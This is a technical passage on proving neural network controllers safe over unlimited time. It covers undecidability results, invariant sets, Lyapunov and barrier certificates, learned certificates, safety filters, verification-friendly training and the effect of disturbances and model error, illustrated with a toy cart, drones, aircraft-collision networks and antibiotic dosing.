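CORA's partial proof for CartPole might extend to unlimited time. It starts with the cart's position and the pole's angle within 0.04 of zero, and the cart's velocity and the pole's rotation rate within 0.02. After 10 seconds (500 steps), the position, angle and rotation rate are all within 0.001 of zero, well inside their starting ranges. The specification doesn't limit the cart's velocity. If CORA's computed set also keeps that velocity within 0.02 of zero at the end, every trajectory is back inside the initial set, and the same proof would bound the system's behaviour for unlimited time.

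## Proofs for unlimited time by invariants and Lyapunov functions

A proof that covers 500 steps does not show that step 501 is safe. To cover every later step at once, a verifier needs an invariant set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. Finding such a set can be hard, and for some safe systems no method will produce a proof.

### No algorithm settles every loop

According to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023), Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in 1994 that reachability is undecidable for piecewise affine maps in two dimensions. Such a map divides a bounded region of the plane into polygons and applies a linear function plus a constant on each. Undecidable means that no algorithm can determine, for every map and starting point, whether applying the map repeatedly ever leads to a given target.

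The proof constructs a map that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and no algorithm can tell for every machine whether it will halt. The tape on each side of the head works as a stack of bits, which can be encoded as a single base-4 fraction s, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. For example, the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes s = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

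Simple arithmetic then operates the stack. If the top bit is 0, s lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, s lies between 3/4 and 1, so ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3) equals the top bit. Removing a top bit of 1 changes s to 4s − 3, and adding one changes s to s/4 + 3/4. Two numbers hold the two stacks, and a larger base leaves room for the machine's internal state as an extra digit. Each step of the machine depends only on the leading digits, so it is an affine function on each of finitely many boxes. As *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) explains, the target can then be the set of points that encode a halted machine. If those points are the unsafe states, the loop is safe exactly when the machine runs forever.

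A ReLU network is continuous, but a piecewise affine map may jump where two pieces meet. The encoding avoids this problem because its boxes have gaps between them. For example, no stack corresponds to a number between 1/2 and 3/4. A continuous piecewise linear function can bridge the gaps, and ReLU networks can represent every such function exactly. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes a similar result by Siegelmann and Sontag that is directly about neural networks. Their neurons clip each input z to the range from 0 to 1, which is the same as computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

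No algorithm can decide unlimited-time safety for all ReLU loops, even with two state variables, a single known starting point and no disturbance. This result depends on exact arithmetic and an unlimited horizon. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for a stack of only 26 symbols. A loop on a real computer also has finitely many states, so in principle we could check its safety by running it until a state repeats, but two 64-bit numbers have about 10³⁸ combinations.

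No sound method can prove every safe loop safe, however long it runs. Simulating an unsafe loop from a known start eventually exposes the failure, so if such a method existed, running it alongside the simulation would decide every case, which is impossible.

With one state variable, as in the cart example, nobody knows whether a general algorithm exists, even for maps with only two pieces. For purely affine maps, which have no kinks, Kannan and Lipton showed in the 1980s that an algorithm can decide whether the map ever takes one given point to another, in any number of dimensions.

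### Checking one step instead of all of them

An undecidable class of problems can still contain many easy ones, and the cart is one of them. For every positive c up to 2.5, the positions with |x| ≤ c form an invariant set, because a cart within 2.5 of the mark never moves further from it. So a cart that starts within 2.4 of the mark never reaches the ledge at 10, however many steps it takes.

A verifier for single evaluations can check this. For c = 2.4, one pass of linear bound propagation gives an upper bound of exactly 2.38 on the next position.

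The verifier still needs some accuracy. An error of 0.03 per step was enough to make the proof fail when the verifier followed the cart forwards from 2.4. The same error would make the invariance check fail for c = 2.4, because 2.38 + 0.03 is more than 2.4. But the verifier now has to reduce the error for only one step, so any splitting applies to one copy of the network and the plant instead of dozens.

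### Lyapunov functions

An invariant set keeps the system in safe territory, but it doesn't bring the system to its goal. At 2.5, for example, the cart stays where it is. To prove that a system settles at an equilibrium x\*, a state in which the closed loop stays put, engineers use a Lyapunov function. This function V assigns a number to every state, like a measure of energy. Write g for the closed loop without disturbances, so that x(t+1) = g(x(t)). On an invariant set S that contains x\*, V must satisfy:

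- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1.

After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero and the state approaches x\*. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which this happens.

For the cart, V(x) = |x| works. Within 2 of the mark, V falls by at least 5% per step, so κ can be 0.05. This value guarantees that a cart starting at 2 is within 0.01 of the mark after 104 steps. The cart gets there in 19 steps, because V falls by 30% per step once the cart is within 1 of the mark.

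The set S usually has a curved boundary that depends on V, but verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found a way to state the conditions on a box B. They choose a threshold ρ and verify that every x in B satisfies at least one of these:

- V(x) ≥ ρ.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) lies in B.

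Let S be the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ. The second condition applies to every state in S, so the next state is in B and its V is no larger, which means it is also in S. This one check therefore proves both invariance and convergence. The verifier bounds a function that contains the controller once, the plant once and V twice, with no chain of time steps.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box B, and then looked for the largest set {V(x) < ρ} that fits inside it. On the box from −3 to 3, the cart fails this stricter test because V rises at points beyond 2.5. It passes Yang and colleagues' version with ρ = 2.4.

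The earlier approach can also certify too small a region when V does fall everywhere. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the state lies in a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, each step multiplies both coordinates by 0.9, and V is the squared distance from the centre. Every state in the square converges to the centre, and their condition certifies the whole square. The earlier approach certifies only the inscribed circle, which covers 79% of the area. With six dimensions instead of two, the inscribed ball would fill only 8% of the box, and with twelve it would fill 0.03%.

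### Barrier certificates and k-induction

If safety is the only requirement, convergence is unnecessary. A barrier certificate is a function h whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the initial set.
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe x.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

The function h is another way to describe an invariant set, the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. For the cart, h(x) = 2.5 − |x| works.

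In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition limits how fast h can fall. Li and colleagues require the rate of change of h to be at least −αh(x), for some positive α. This lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does. They put this condition into a form that α,β-CROWN can check on a box, and do the same for contraction. For random disturbances, related certificates bound the probability of failure.

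Bounded disturbances require only a small change. Li and colleagues let a disturbance raise V by up to v in one step, and show that the set V(x) ≤ ρ is still invariant if v/κ ≤ ρ. If wind can move the cart by 0.1 per step and κ = 0.05, then v/κ = 2, so the set of positions within 2 of the mark remains invariant. A direct calculation confirms this, since 1.2 × 2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 2. The wind reduces the guaranteed range from 2.5 to 2.

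Sometimes a set is safe but not invariant, because the loop could leave it from states that it never visits. K-induction can still succeed by using several consecutive states as the premise. A set P is k-inductive if:

- Every trajectory from the initial set stays in P for its first k states.
- Whenever k consecutive states lie in P, the next one does too.

Together these conditions keep every trajectory in P forever. With k = 1, P is an ordinary invariant set that contains the initial set.

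The plant that turns its state by 45 degrees per step shows how this helps. Let P be the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that both start between −0.7 and 0.7. P isn't invariant, because the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, √2). But two steps turn the state by 90 degrees, which maps P onto itself, so if two consecutive states are in P, the next one is too. Every starting state is at most 0.99 from the origin, and so is the state after it. Both are therefore in P, and 2-induction proves that the system never leaves P. However, the second condition involves k steps, so a verifier has to unroll the loop, with all the difficulties that brings.

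### Learning a candidate and testing it

For a realistic plant, nobody can write down V by inspection, so researchers often represent it with a second neural network and train it together with the controller. In counterexample-guided synthesis, they alternate between searching for states that violate the conditions and training both networks on those states. The final proof doesn't depend on how V was found, so the training need not be sound.

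Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, describe one such cycle:

1. Train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the plant.
2. Train V for this controller, penalizing every sampled state at which V fails to fall.
3. Train both together. Every ten rounds of training, use gradients to search for new violations and add them to the training data.
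4. Cut the region into cells, and use an optimization solver to bound the largest change in V on each. If every bound is negative, stop. Otherwise add the solver's counterexamples to the data and return to step 3.

Starting from a random controller often fails, because the loop may be so unstable that no V exists. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also build some of the conditions into the form of V. Their best design, PLNet, sets V to half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network that scales distances by factors between two fixed limits. This makes V positive away from the equilibrium whatever the weights are, so the solver has to check only that V decreases.

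They tested six designs on two systems with only two state variables each, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. For four of the designs, the table gives the certified area averaged over five runs, first within the training region and then after verification was extended to further rings around it.

| Design of V | Pendulum | Pendulum, extended | Solver rounds, pendulum | Path | Path, extended |
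|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 1.0 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network | 50 | 256 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

All four designs passed the solver within the 15-minute limit in every run. Structure helped, since the PLNet runs needed only one round and certified the largest areas on the pendulum. But a plain quadratic function beat every network on the extended path task. In a separate pendulum test with one run per setting, halving PLNet's upper stretching limit raised the extended area from 558 to 1,511. Both results suggest that a flexible V can be a disadvantage if its shape makes large regions harder to certify.

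Ledesma Martin and Pauli required V to fall throughout the training region, as did the earlier methods that Yang and colleagues criticized. Even PLNet certified only 23% of the pendulum's training region, which has an area of 576. The task was also fairly easy, because the motor could produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Yang and colleagues used a motor with only a third of the torque needed to do that, so it had to swing the pendulum back and forth to get it upright.

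### Where the proofs remain hard

Splitting alone cannot prove that V falls all the way to the equilibrium x\*. V has to fall everywhere except at x\*, where it is zero and cannot fall. Suppose a verifier covers the cart's positions from 1 down towards 0 with boxes from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. V falls by a positive amount on each box, but no finite number of these boxes reaches zero. A box that includes zero has no margin, so any error in its bound makes the proof fail. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, where the bounds have to be tightest.

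Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check. They acknowledge that this does not prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, though under further conditions it can show that the state ends up near it. Li and colleagues state a condition under which every trajectory of a continuous-time system enters a small set around the equilibrium in finite time and never leaves, which is enough for most safety claims.

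Verifying a whole region is also harder than verifying small boxes around individual images. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, report that bounds computed over the full region at once are extremely loose. Cutting the region into equal pieces wastes effort, because some parts need a much finer division than others. Their training method covers the region with a list of boxes and trains the networks to improve the verifier's bound on each one. After each pass through the data, it halves the boxes that still fail, along the dimension that helps most. The final verification can start from the same boxes.

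Shi and colleagues compared their results with those of Yang and colleagues on a 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane:

| What the controller receives | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Growth in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Sensor outputs | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

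The first drone has six state variables, so a volume 16 times as large is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. The speedup comes both from easier networks and from reusing the boxes. Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup, a factor of five, for the 2D quadrotor but don't specify which version they mean.

The longer times in the second row show the effect of dimension. A controller that receives only sensor outputs needs an observer, here another network, to estimate the state. The proof then has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. Yang and colleagues were the first to prove stability for neural controllers of this kind, but their proof allows uncertainty only in the starting conditions, so it does not cover sensor noise during the run.

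### Reusing a proof about the plant

For some plants, control engineers have already done the hardest part. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* presents a method, VerSAILLE, that starts from a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are acceptable in each state. The method has three stages:

1. Prove that any controller that follows the envelope keeps the plant safe for unlimited time. The proof uses a logic for programs that contain differential equations, and provides an invariant set.
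2. Derive a formula that relates each state to the acceptable actions.
3. Search the invariant set for a state in which the network's action violates the formula. If a sound verifier shows that there is none, the network has the same unlimited-time guarantee as the envelope.

A car approaching another from behind illustrates the idea. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the time between decisions. Full braking is acceptable while the gap exceeds the stopping distance v²/(2B). Coasting is acceptable if the car will still have room to brake at the next decision, so p must exceed vT + v²/(2B). At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and one decision per second, the car may coast only if the gap is more than 20 metres. The network can choose any acceptable action, perhaps to save fuel or give a smoother ride.

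Conditions like this one contain squares and products, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore developed Mosaic, which replaces such conditions with piecewise linear ones and passes those to an existing verifier. The replacement may produce false counterexamples, but each counterexample belongs to a region where the ReLU network is linear, so an exact solver can check the original condition there without encoding the whole network.

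They applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each, for an intruder in level flight. They proved two of the eight networks safe for unlimited time, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", in less than half an hour each. For each of the other six, Mosaic took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to map every region where the network broke the rule, and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one of these cases, the network reverses a previous climb advisory to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

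The proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and the two safe networks had counterexamples once the intruder could climb or descend. Each new advisory selects the network for the next decision, so an encounter can pass from a safe network to an unsafe one. The complete system therefore has not been proved safe, even for level flight.

### An invariant for antibiotic doses

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, divide the work similarly but construct the invariant themselves. Their controller chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Every 12 hours, it receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

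In their model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then decays. The network has to satisfy one condition at every concentration c from zero to the safe limit:

c + (peak concentration from the new dose) ≤ safe limit.

If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the next dose may add at most 8 at its peak. The peak is proportional to the dose, so this condition is linear in the network's output, and the network verifier Marabou can check it.

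The proof for unlimited time is by induction on the number of doses, and it assumes that each dose peaks before the next is given. When the network makes a decision, the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling, so the total cannot exceed c plus the new peak. Sirman and colleagues checked this argument with Rocq, a proof assistant that verifies each logical step. The argument holds for any patient whose constants satisfy its assumptions, but Marabou has to check the network again for each new set of constants.

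The guarantee covers only overdoses. A network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. They trained it on 50 simulated patients. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the proof.

The formal statement also has a gap. After the first dose, its running total counts only the doses the controller has given and omits any drug that was in the blood at the start. The gap looks repairable. If the network receives the measured total, the same induction works, because the leftover drug only decays.

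### Safety filters

An invariant set can also protect a system with an unverified network. A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant and computes the next state that each proposed action would produce. If that state is outside the set, the filter substitutes an action that keeps the system inside, usually the one closest to the proposed action.

Suppose the cart is at 2.4 and the filter has to keep it within 2.5 of the mark. Without a push, the cart would move to 2.88, so the push must be −0.38 or stronger. If the network outputs −0.1, the filter changes it to −0.38, but it would leave an output of −0.45 unchanged. The network's size doesn't matter, because the filter uses only the network's output.

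In continuous time, filters often rely on control barrier functions. Sirman and colleagues credit Ames and colleagues with introducing this method. It finds a suitable action at each step by solving a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which is fast enough to do while the system operates.

The filter works only if every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the system inside. For the cart, whose push is limited to 0.5, this is true only up to 2.5. At 3, even the strongest push leaves the cart at 3.1, so a filter cannot bring it back. Li and colleagues show how to verify this requirement in advance for plants whose rate of change is linear in the action. The best action is then always at a corner of the allowed range, so the verifier needs to check only those corners.

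A filter guarantees safety but not progress. If a network always pushed the cart outwards, the filter would hold it at 2.5 forever. The filter also needs the current state and the plant's equations. At the edge of its range, the filter has no spare force, so even a small measurement error could let the cart escape.

Verification in advance can be combined with filtering at run time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer suggest using the counterexample regions from Mosaic to build fallback controllers. The network's action is already proven acceptable in the rest of the invariant set, so a fallback would have to act only in those regions.

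## Training controllers that are easier to verify over long horizons

Two controllers can perform the same task safely, yet one can be much harder to prove safe. The ARCH-COMP navigation benchmark contains such a pair. A simplified robot starts near the point (3, 3), with each coordinate uncertain by 0.1. It must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region around the origin after six seconds, or 30 control steps. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. According to Sasaki and colleagues, one was trained with standard reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the other with a version that uses sets of states instead of single states.

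| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both controllers safe, so the difference is in how tight the bounds are. With the second controller, CROWN-Reach could use pieces eight times wider in one coordinate and about three times wider in the other. Its running time fell only sixfold, probably because it analyzes the pieces in parallel.

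CORA's developers also invented this kind of training, but the other two tools, which come from different groups, showed a gain too. The evidence comes from only one pair of networks on one task, and the gain could be much smaller elsewhere.

### Training on sets of states

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, developed the method for classifiers. The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each training input and trains the network on the result. Networks trained this way often withstand attacks but remain hard to verify, because the bounds on their outputs are still loose. Set-based training includes the size of those bounds in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For each training input x, it works as follows:

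1. Enclose all inputs within ε of x in a zonotope, and propagate it through the network to get a zonotope that contains every possible output.
2. Compute the loss, (1 − τ)·(error at the centre of the output set) + (τ/ε)·(size of the output set).
3. Differentiate the loss with respect to the centre and the generators. This gives every possible output its own gradient, and the size term pulls each output towards the centre.
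4. Pass these gradients back through the layers and update the weights.

The setting τ, between 0 and 1, determines how much accuracy to trade for smaller output sets. If the output set is small enough, a single pass can verify the network without splitting. In a closed loop, a smaller set of actions can also shrink the set of states at the next step, which tightens the network's bounds there.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to controllers. The algorithm trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the total future reward of an action. At each step, it computes a zonotope of all the actions the actor could choose if its observation were wrong by up to ε. The simulated plant receives only the action at the centre, but training penalizes the logarithm of the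 set's width and applies a similar penalty to the critic's output set. Wendl and colleagues report that they could verify the resulting agents for input perturbations up to nine times larger than with standard training.

A small set of actions does not guarantee that the closed loop is stable, however. Suppose the toy cart's controller pushes by −kx near the mark. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the growth of separate bounds on state and action from a factor of 1.7 per step to 1.5, but the cart also returns more slowly, with its distance from the mark multiplied by 0.9 each step instead of 0.7. With k = 0, every state gets the same action, so the action set has zero width, but the cart moves farther and farther from the mark. The reward therefore has to keep training from lowering k so far that the cart no longer returns.

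### Training the loop to contract

Contraction is a property of the whole closed loop. A loop is contracting in a region if any two trajectories there approach each other at a fixed rate. If g is one step of the loop, this means that for some distance d and some L below 1,

d(g(x), g(y)) ≤ L·d(x, y).

If L is below 1 and the computed sets stay inside the region, the accumulated error is at most ε/(1 − L), where ε is the most error the verifier can add in one step.

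The distance d can be a weighted distance instead of the ordinary one. In one step, two carts at 2.0 and 2.1 move to 1.9 and 2.02, so the ordinary gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.12, although both eventually return to the mark. Suppose d instead multiplies the length of a short gap at position x by a weight of 1/(2.5 − |x|)². From any x between 1 and 2.5, a step multiplies the ordinary gap by 1.2. It also multiplies the cart's distance from 2.5 by 1.2, which divides the weight by 1.44. The weighted gap is therefore multiplied by 1.2/1.44, or about 0.83. Within 1 of the mark, a step multiplies the weighted gap by 0.7 or less.

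With this weighting, the loop contracts everywhere between −2.5 and 2.5, and the accumulated error is at most six times the single-step error. But the single-step error must be measured with the same weights, which make even a small error large near 2.5. An error of 0.03 per step was therefore enough to make the proof fail for a cart starting at 2.4.

With several state variables, a matrix M(x), called a metric, gives the weights for every direction at every state. The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them, measured with these weights. In continuous time, the distance shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ if the matrix

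MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. Here J contains the derivatives of the loop's rate of change with respect to the state, and Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. Over a time δ, this gives L = e⁻ᶜᵟ.

As with Lyapunov functions, a second network can learn the contraction metric M together with the controller. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) does this for an inverted pendulum with two state variables. Davydov divides a region of the state space into 256 boxes, computes a range for every entry of the contraction matrix on each box, and combines the ranges into one worst-case matrix per box. The training loss is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of these matrices. When the loss reaches zero, the proof for that region is complete, and training continues on a slightly larger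 region.

The first region extended 1.8 degrees either side of upright, and after 20,000 rounds of training the certified region extended 160 degrees, with rotation rates of up to 5.33 radians per second. The motor could produce four times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Davydov set the rate c to zero, so the proof shows only that trajectories never move apart in the metric. This corresponds to L = 1, where the error limit still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

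His worst-case matrix also loses information by ignoring the signs of the off-diagonal entries. For example, a three-by-three matrix whose entries are all −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but changing the off-diagonal entries to +1 gives it an eigenvalue of 1. The test can therefore fail even when the contraction matrix is known exactly.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses a test that keeps the signs of the matrix entries. Given a range for each entry of an n-by-n matrix, the test finds the exact worst case by checking 2ⁿ particular matrices. For ten state variables that is 1,024 matrices, whereas trying every combination of extreme entries would take more than 10³⁰.

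They also rearrange the contraction condition to reduce dependency loss. With one state variable, M = Θ², and the condition is that 2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ² is never positive. They rewrite this expression as 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)), in which Θ appears less often. In one of their examples, Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, its rate of change Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Range arithmetic on the first form gives −5.75 to 1.5, which includes positive values and so doesn't prove contraction. The second form gives −5 to 0, which does.

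Harapanahalli and colleagues used this method on a quadrotor with ten state variables. The controller and the metric each had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training started on a region 1% of the final size and enlarged it in 100 stages, with each region cut into 100 boxes. After 644 seconds on a desktop computer, they had a controller, a metric and a proof of contraction at rate c = 0.1. The final region allows positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees.

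At that rate, the distance between trajectories takes about seven seconds to halve. With steps of 0.1 seconds, L is about 0.99, so the accumulated error could still reach 100 times the single-step error.

The proof holds only while the drone remains inside the region, and no controller can keep it there from every starting state. A drone flying outwards at the edge will leave the region, because its motors can change its velocity only gradually. The same is true of Davydov's pendulum. For a guarantee over unlimited time, the drone has to start close enough to a planned flight path that the contraction keeps it in the region.

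Harapanahalli and colleagues give a formula for how close to the planned path a system must start for the guarantee to hold. The metric's weights can differ by a factor of up to 50, so ordinary distances may temporarily grow by a factor of √50, or about 7. For a drone hovering at the centre of the region, the tightest limit is the tilt of π/8 radians. Dividing that by √50 gives a guaranteed starting range of only about 0.056, measured as a combined distance over all ten variables. The real range is probably much wider. In simulations of 100 random starts, some trajectories left the region, but the controller brought them back to the planned path.

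The method also does not limit the control inputs, though real motors would, and it assumes the network acts continuously. Harapanahalli and colleagues list bounded inputs and a proof of invariance as future work.

### Lengthening the horizon during training

A third approach trains directly against the result of a multi-step verification. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, start with a short horizon and lengthen it during training. They begin with a controller from an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method and divide the initial set into cells. For k = 1, 2, and so on up to the target horizon, they then do the following:

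1. Use α,β-CROWN to compute, for each cell, a box that contains every state the loop can reach at step k.
2. If a box overlaps an unsafe region, train the controller with a penalty on the overlap, in addition to the usual reward and safety terms. Repeat until no box overlaps or the attempts run out.
3. Store the cells whose boxes come close to an unsafe region, and keep training on them at later values of k. Otherwise, an improvement at step 30 could undo the safety of step 10.

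Suppose a car must avoid the interval from a to b, and the computed box runs from l to u. The penalty is max(u − a, 0)·max(b − l, 0), which is zero when the box is clear of the interval. Its gradient gives a direction for changing the controller's weights to separate the box from the interval.

Differentiating through dozens of steps takes a lot of memory, so Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into segments and start each segment from the box at the end of the previous one. This loses some dependencies, but training pushes the controller towards behaviour that keeps the boxes small anyway. On a lane-following task with a 20-step horizon, segmenting reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25.

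Some cells may still fail at the end. Wu and colleagues group them by the constraint they violate and fine-tune a separate copy of the controller for each group. When the system runs, its starting state determines which copy it uses.

They compared the method with five safe reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the longest horizon for which they could verify every state in the initial set, and the average reward.

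| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best baseline, steps | Reward | Highest baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

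The gap in verified steps comes partly from the strict scoring, because a single cell that fails verification ends the count. In lane following, one baseline passed verification over all 80 steps on 99.8% of the initial region but scored only 7 in this comparison.

Unlike the navigation pair, these controllers also differed in how safe they actually were. Every baseline had safety violations in simulation on every task, so no verifier could have proved those controllers safe from every start over the full target horizon. The new controllers had no violations in simulated episodes of 500 steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from safer behaviour and how much from tighter bounds.

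The horizons are also short in real time. The quadrotors take a step every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. The plants are small ReLU networks that approximate the equations of motion, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons, and the proofs apply to those approximations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a finite-horizon guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant set but argue that it is more practical to obtain.

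### What the easier proofs cost

Training a controller to be easier to verify can reduce its performance. In lane following, the verified controller earned 44% less reward than the best baseline, although that baseline was already safe from more than 99.9% of sampled starts. The loss was 16% on the 3D quadrotor, and rewards were close on the other three tasks. The loss therefore depends heavily on the task, and we could not have predicted from these results that it would be largest in lane following, the simplest one.

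A single controller may also not be enough. Wu and colleagues needed two controllers for the moving vehicles and four for the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles. On the 3D quadrotor, a single controller passed verification on only 75% of the initial region. Every extra controller is another network to store and test, and a small error in measuring the starting state could cause the system to select the wrong one.

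The proof may also cover a smaller range of operation than the task requires. The contracting quadrotor's region excludes roll or pitch beyond 22.5 degrees, which rules out sharp manoeuvres, and the guarantee covers an even smaller range of starting states.

Like Tian and colleagues' abstraction-based training, these methods produce a new network, so they cannot verify a controller that is already in use and cannot be changed. An operator who is free to retrain could start from the existing controller, as Wu and colleagues do with their pretrained ones, but the proof would apply only to the retrained network. The operator would also have to repeat any flight tests or road trials done with the old network.

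## Disturbances, wrong models and cameras

A single-evaluation proof depends only on the network's weights, which are known exactly. A multi-step guarantee also depends on the plant's equations and the disturbance set W, which engineers choose to approximate a physical system. If the approximation is poor, the system can fail even if the proof is correct. For example, extending Wu and colleagues' proofs from their network models of a drone to the drone itself would also require a bound on how far those models differ from the true motion.

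### What the cart's proof assumes

The proof that the toy cart is safe within 2.5 of the mark assumes no wind and a plant that multiplies the position by exactly 1.2 per step.

Wind of up to 0.1 per step, as in the earlier Lyapunov example, shrinks the cart's largest invariant set from |x| ≤ 2.5 to |x| ≤ 2. It also sets a minimum size, because from the edge of a set |x| ≤ c with c below 1, the cart moves to at most 0.7c + 0.1, which is no more than c only if c ≥ 1/3. The invariant sets therefore range from c = 1/3 to c = 2. Without wind the cart settles at the mark, but a steady wind of 0.1 can hold it a third of a unit away.

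If there is no wind but the true growth factor is 1.3, the plant adds 0.3|x| per step. The controller can still remove only 0.5, so the safe boundary falls from 2.5 to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

| True system | Smallest c | Largest c |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor 1.2, no wind | Any positive value | Just under 2.5 for convergence, 2.5 for invariance |
| Growth factor 1.2, wind up to 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
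| Growth factor 1.3, no wind | Any positive value | 1.67 |
| Growth factor 1.3, wind up to 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

A verifier that assumes a factor of 1.2 can prove that a cart starting at 2.4 stays safe indefinitely, but with the true factor of 1.3, that cart passes the ledge at 10 on step 10. As with the two VerticalCAS pilots, no one could detect the difference by checking properties of the network alone.

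Engineers can often account for a model error by treating it as an extra disturbance. The difference between 1.3x and 1.2x is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 while the cart is within 1 of the mark. The proof for wind of up to 0.1 therefore also covers a windless cart with the wrong growth factor, provided it starts within 1 of the mark. Farther from the mark, the model error is larger, so the disturbance bound must be larger.

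### One unknown constant or a new disturbance every step

A growth factor that isn't known exactly still stays the same at every step, whereas wind can change between steps. This difference hardly matters for the cart, because the worst wind always blows outwards at full strength.

Whether a disturbance is constant or can change at every step matters greatly for the plant that turns its state by 45 degrees per step. Suppose the state starts at the origin, and a push of length 0.1 acts on it after each turn. If the push is constant, its effects cancel every eight steps, returning the state to the origin, and the state never gets further than 0.26 away. If the push can change direction at every step, it can always point away from the origin, and the state can be 10 units away after 100 steps.

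A verifier can represent an unknown constant as an additional state variable that never changes. This preserves the link between the steps but adds a dimension. Treating the constant as a new disturbance at every step is simpler and still sound, but it is a form of dependency loss and can make the computed sets much too large. Treating a disturbance that varies between steps as a constant is unsound. JuliaReach's unicycle proof treats the disturbance as constant, so it does not cover disturbances that vary over time.

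### When the treatment of time changes the verdict

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on Euler versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, in which the state jumps once per step instead of moving continuously. They list four specifications as false: two for Tora, one for a single pendulum and one for the airplane. The airplane specification also fails in continuous time, but Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach proved the other three for the continuous plants in the 2026 competition.

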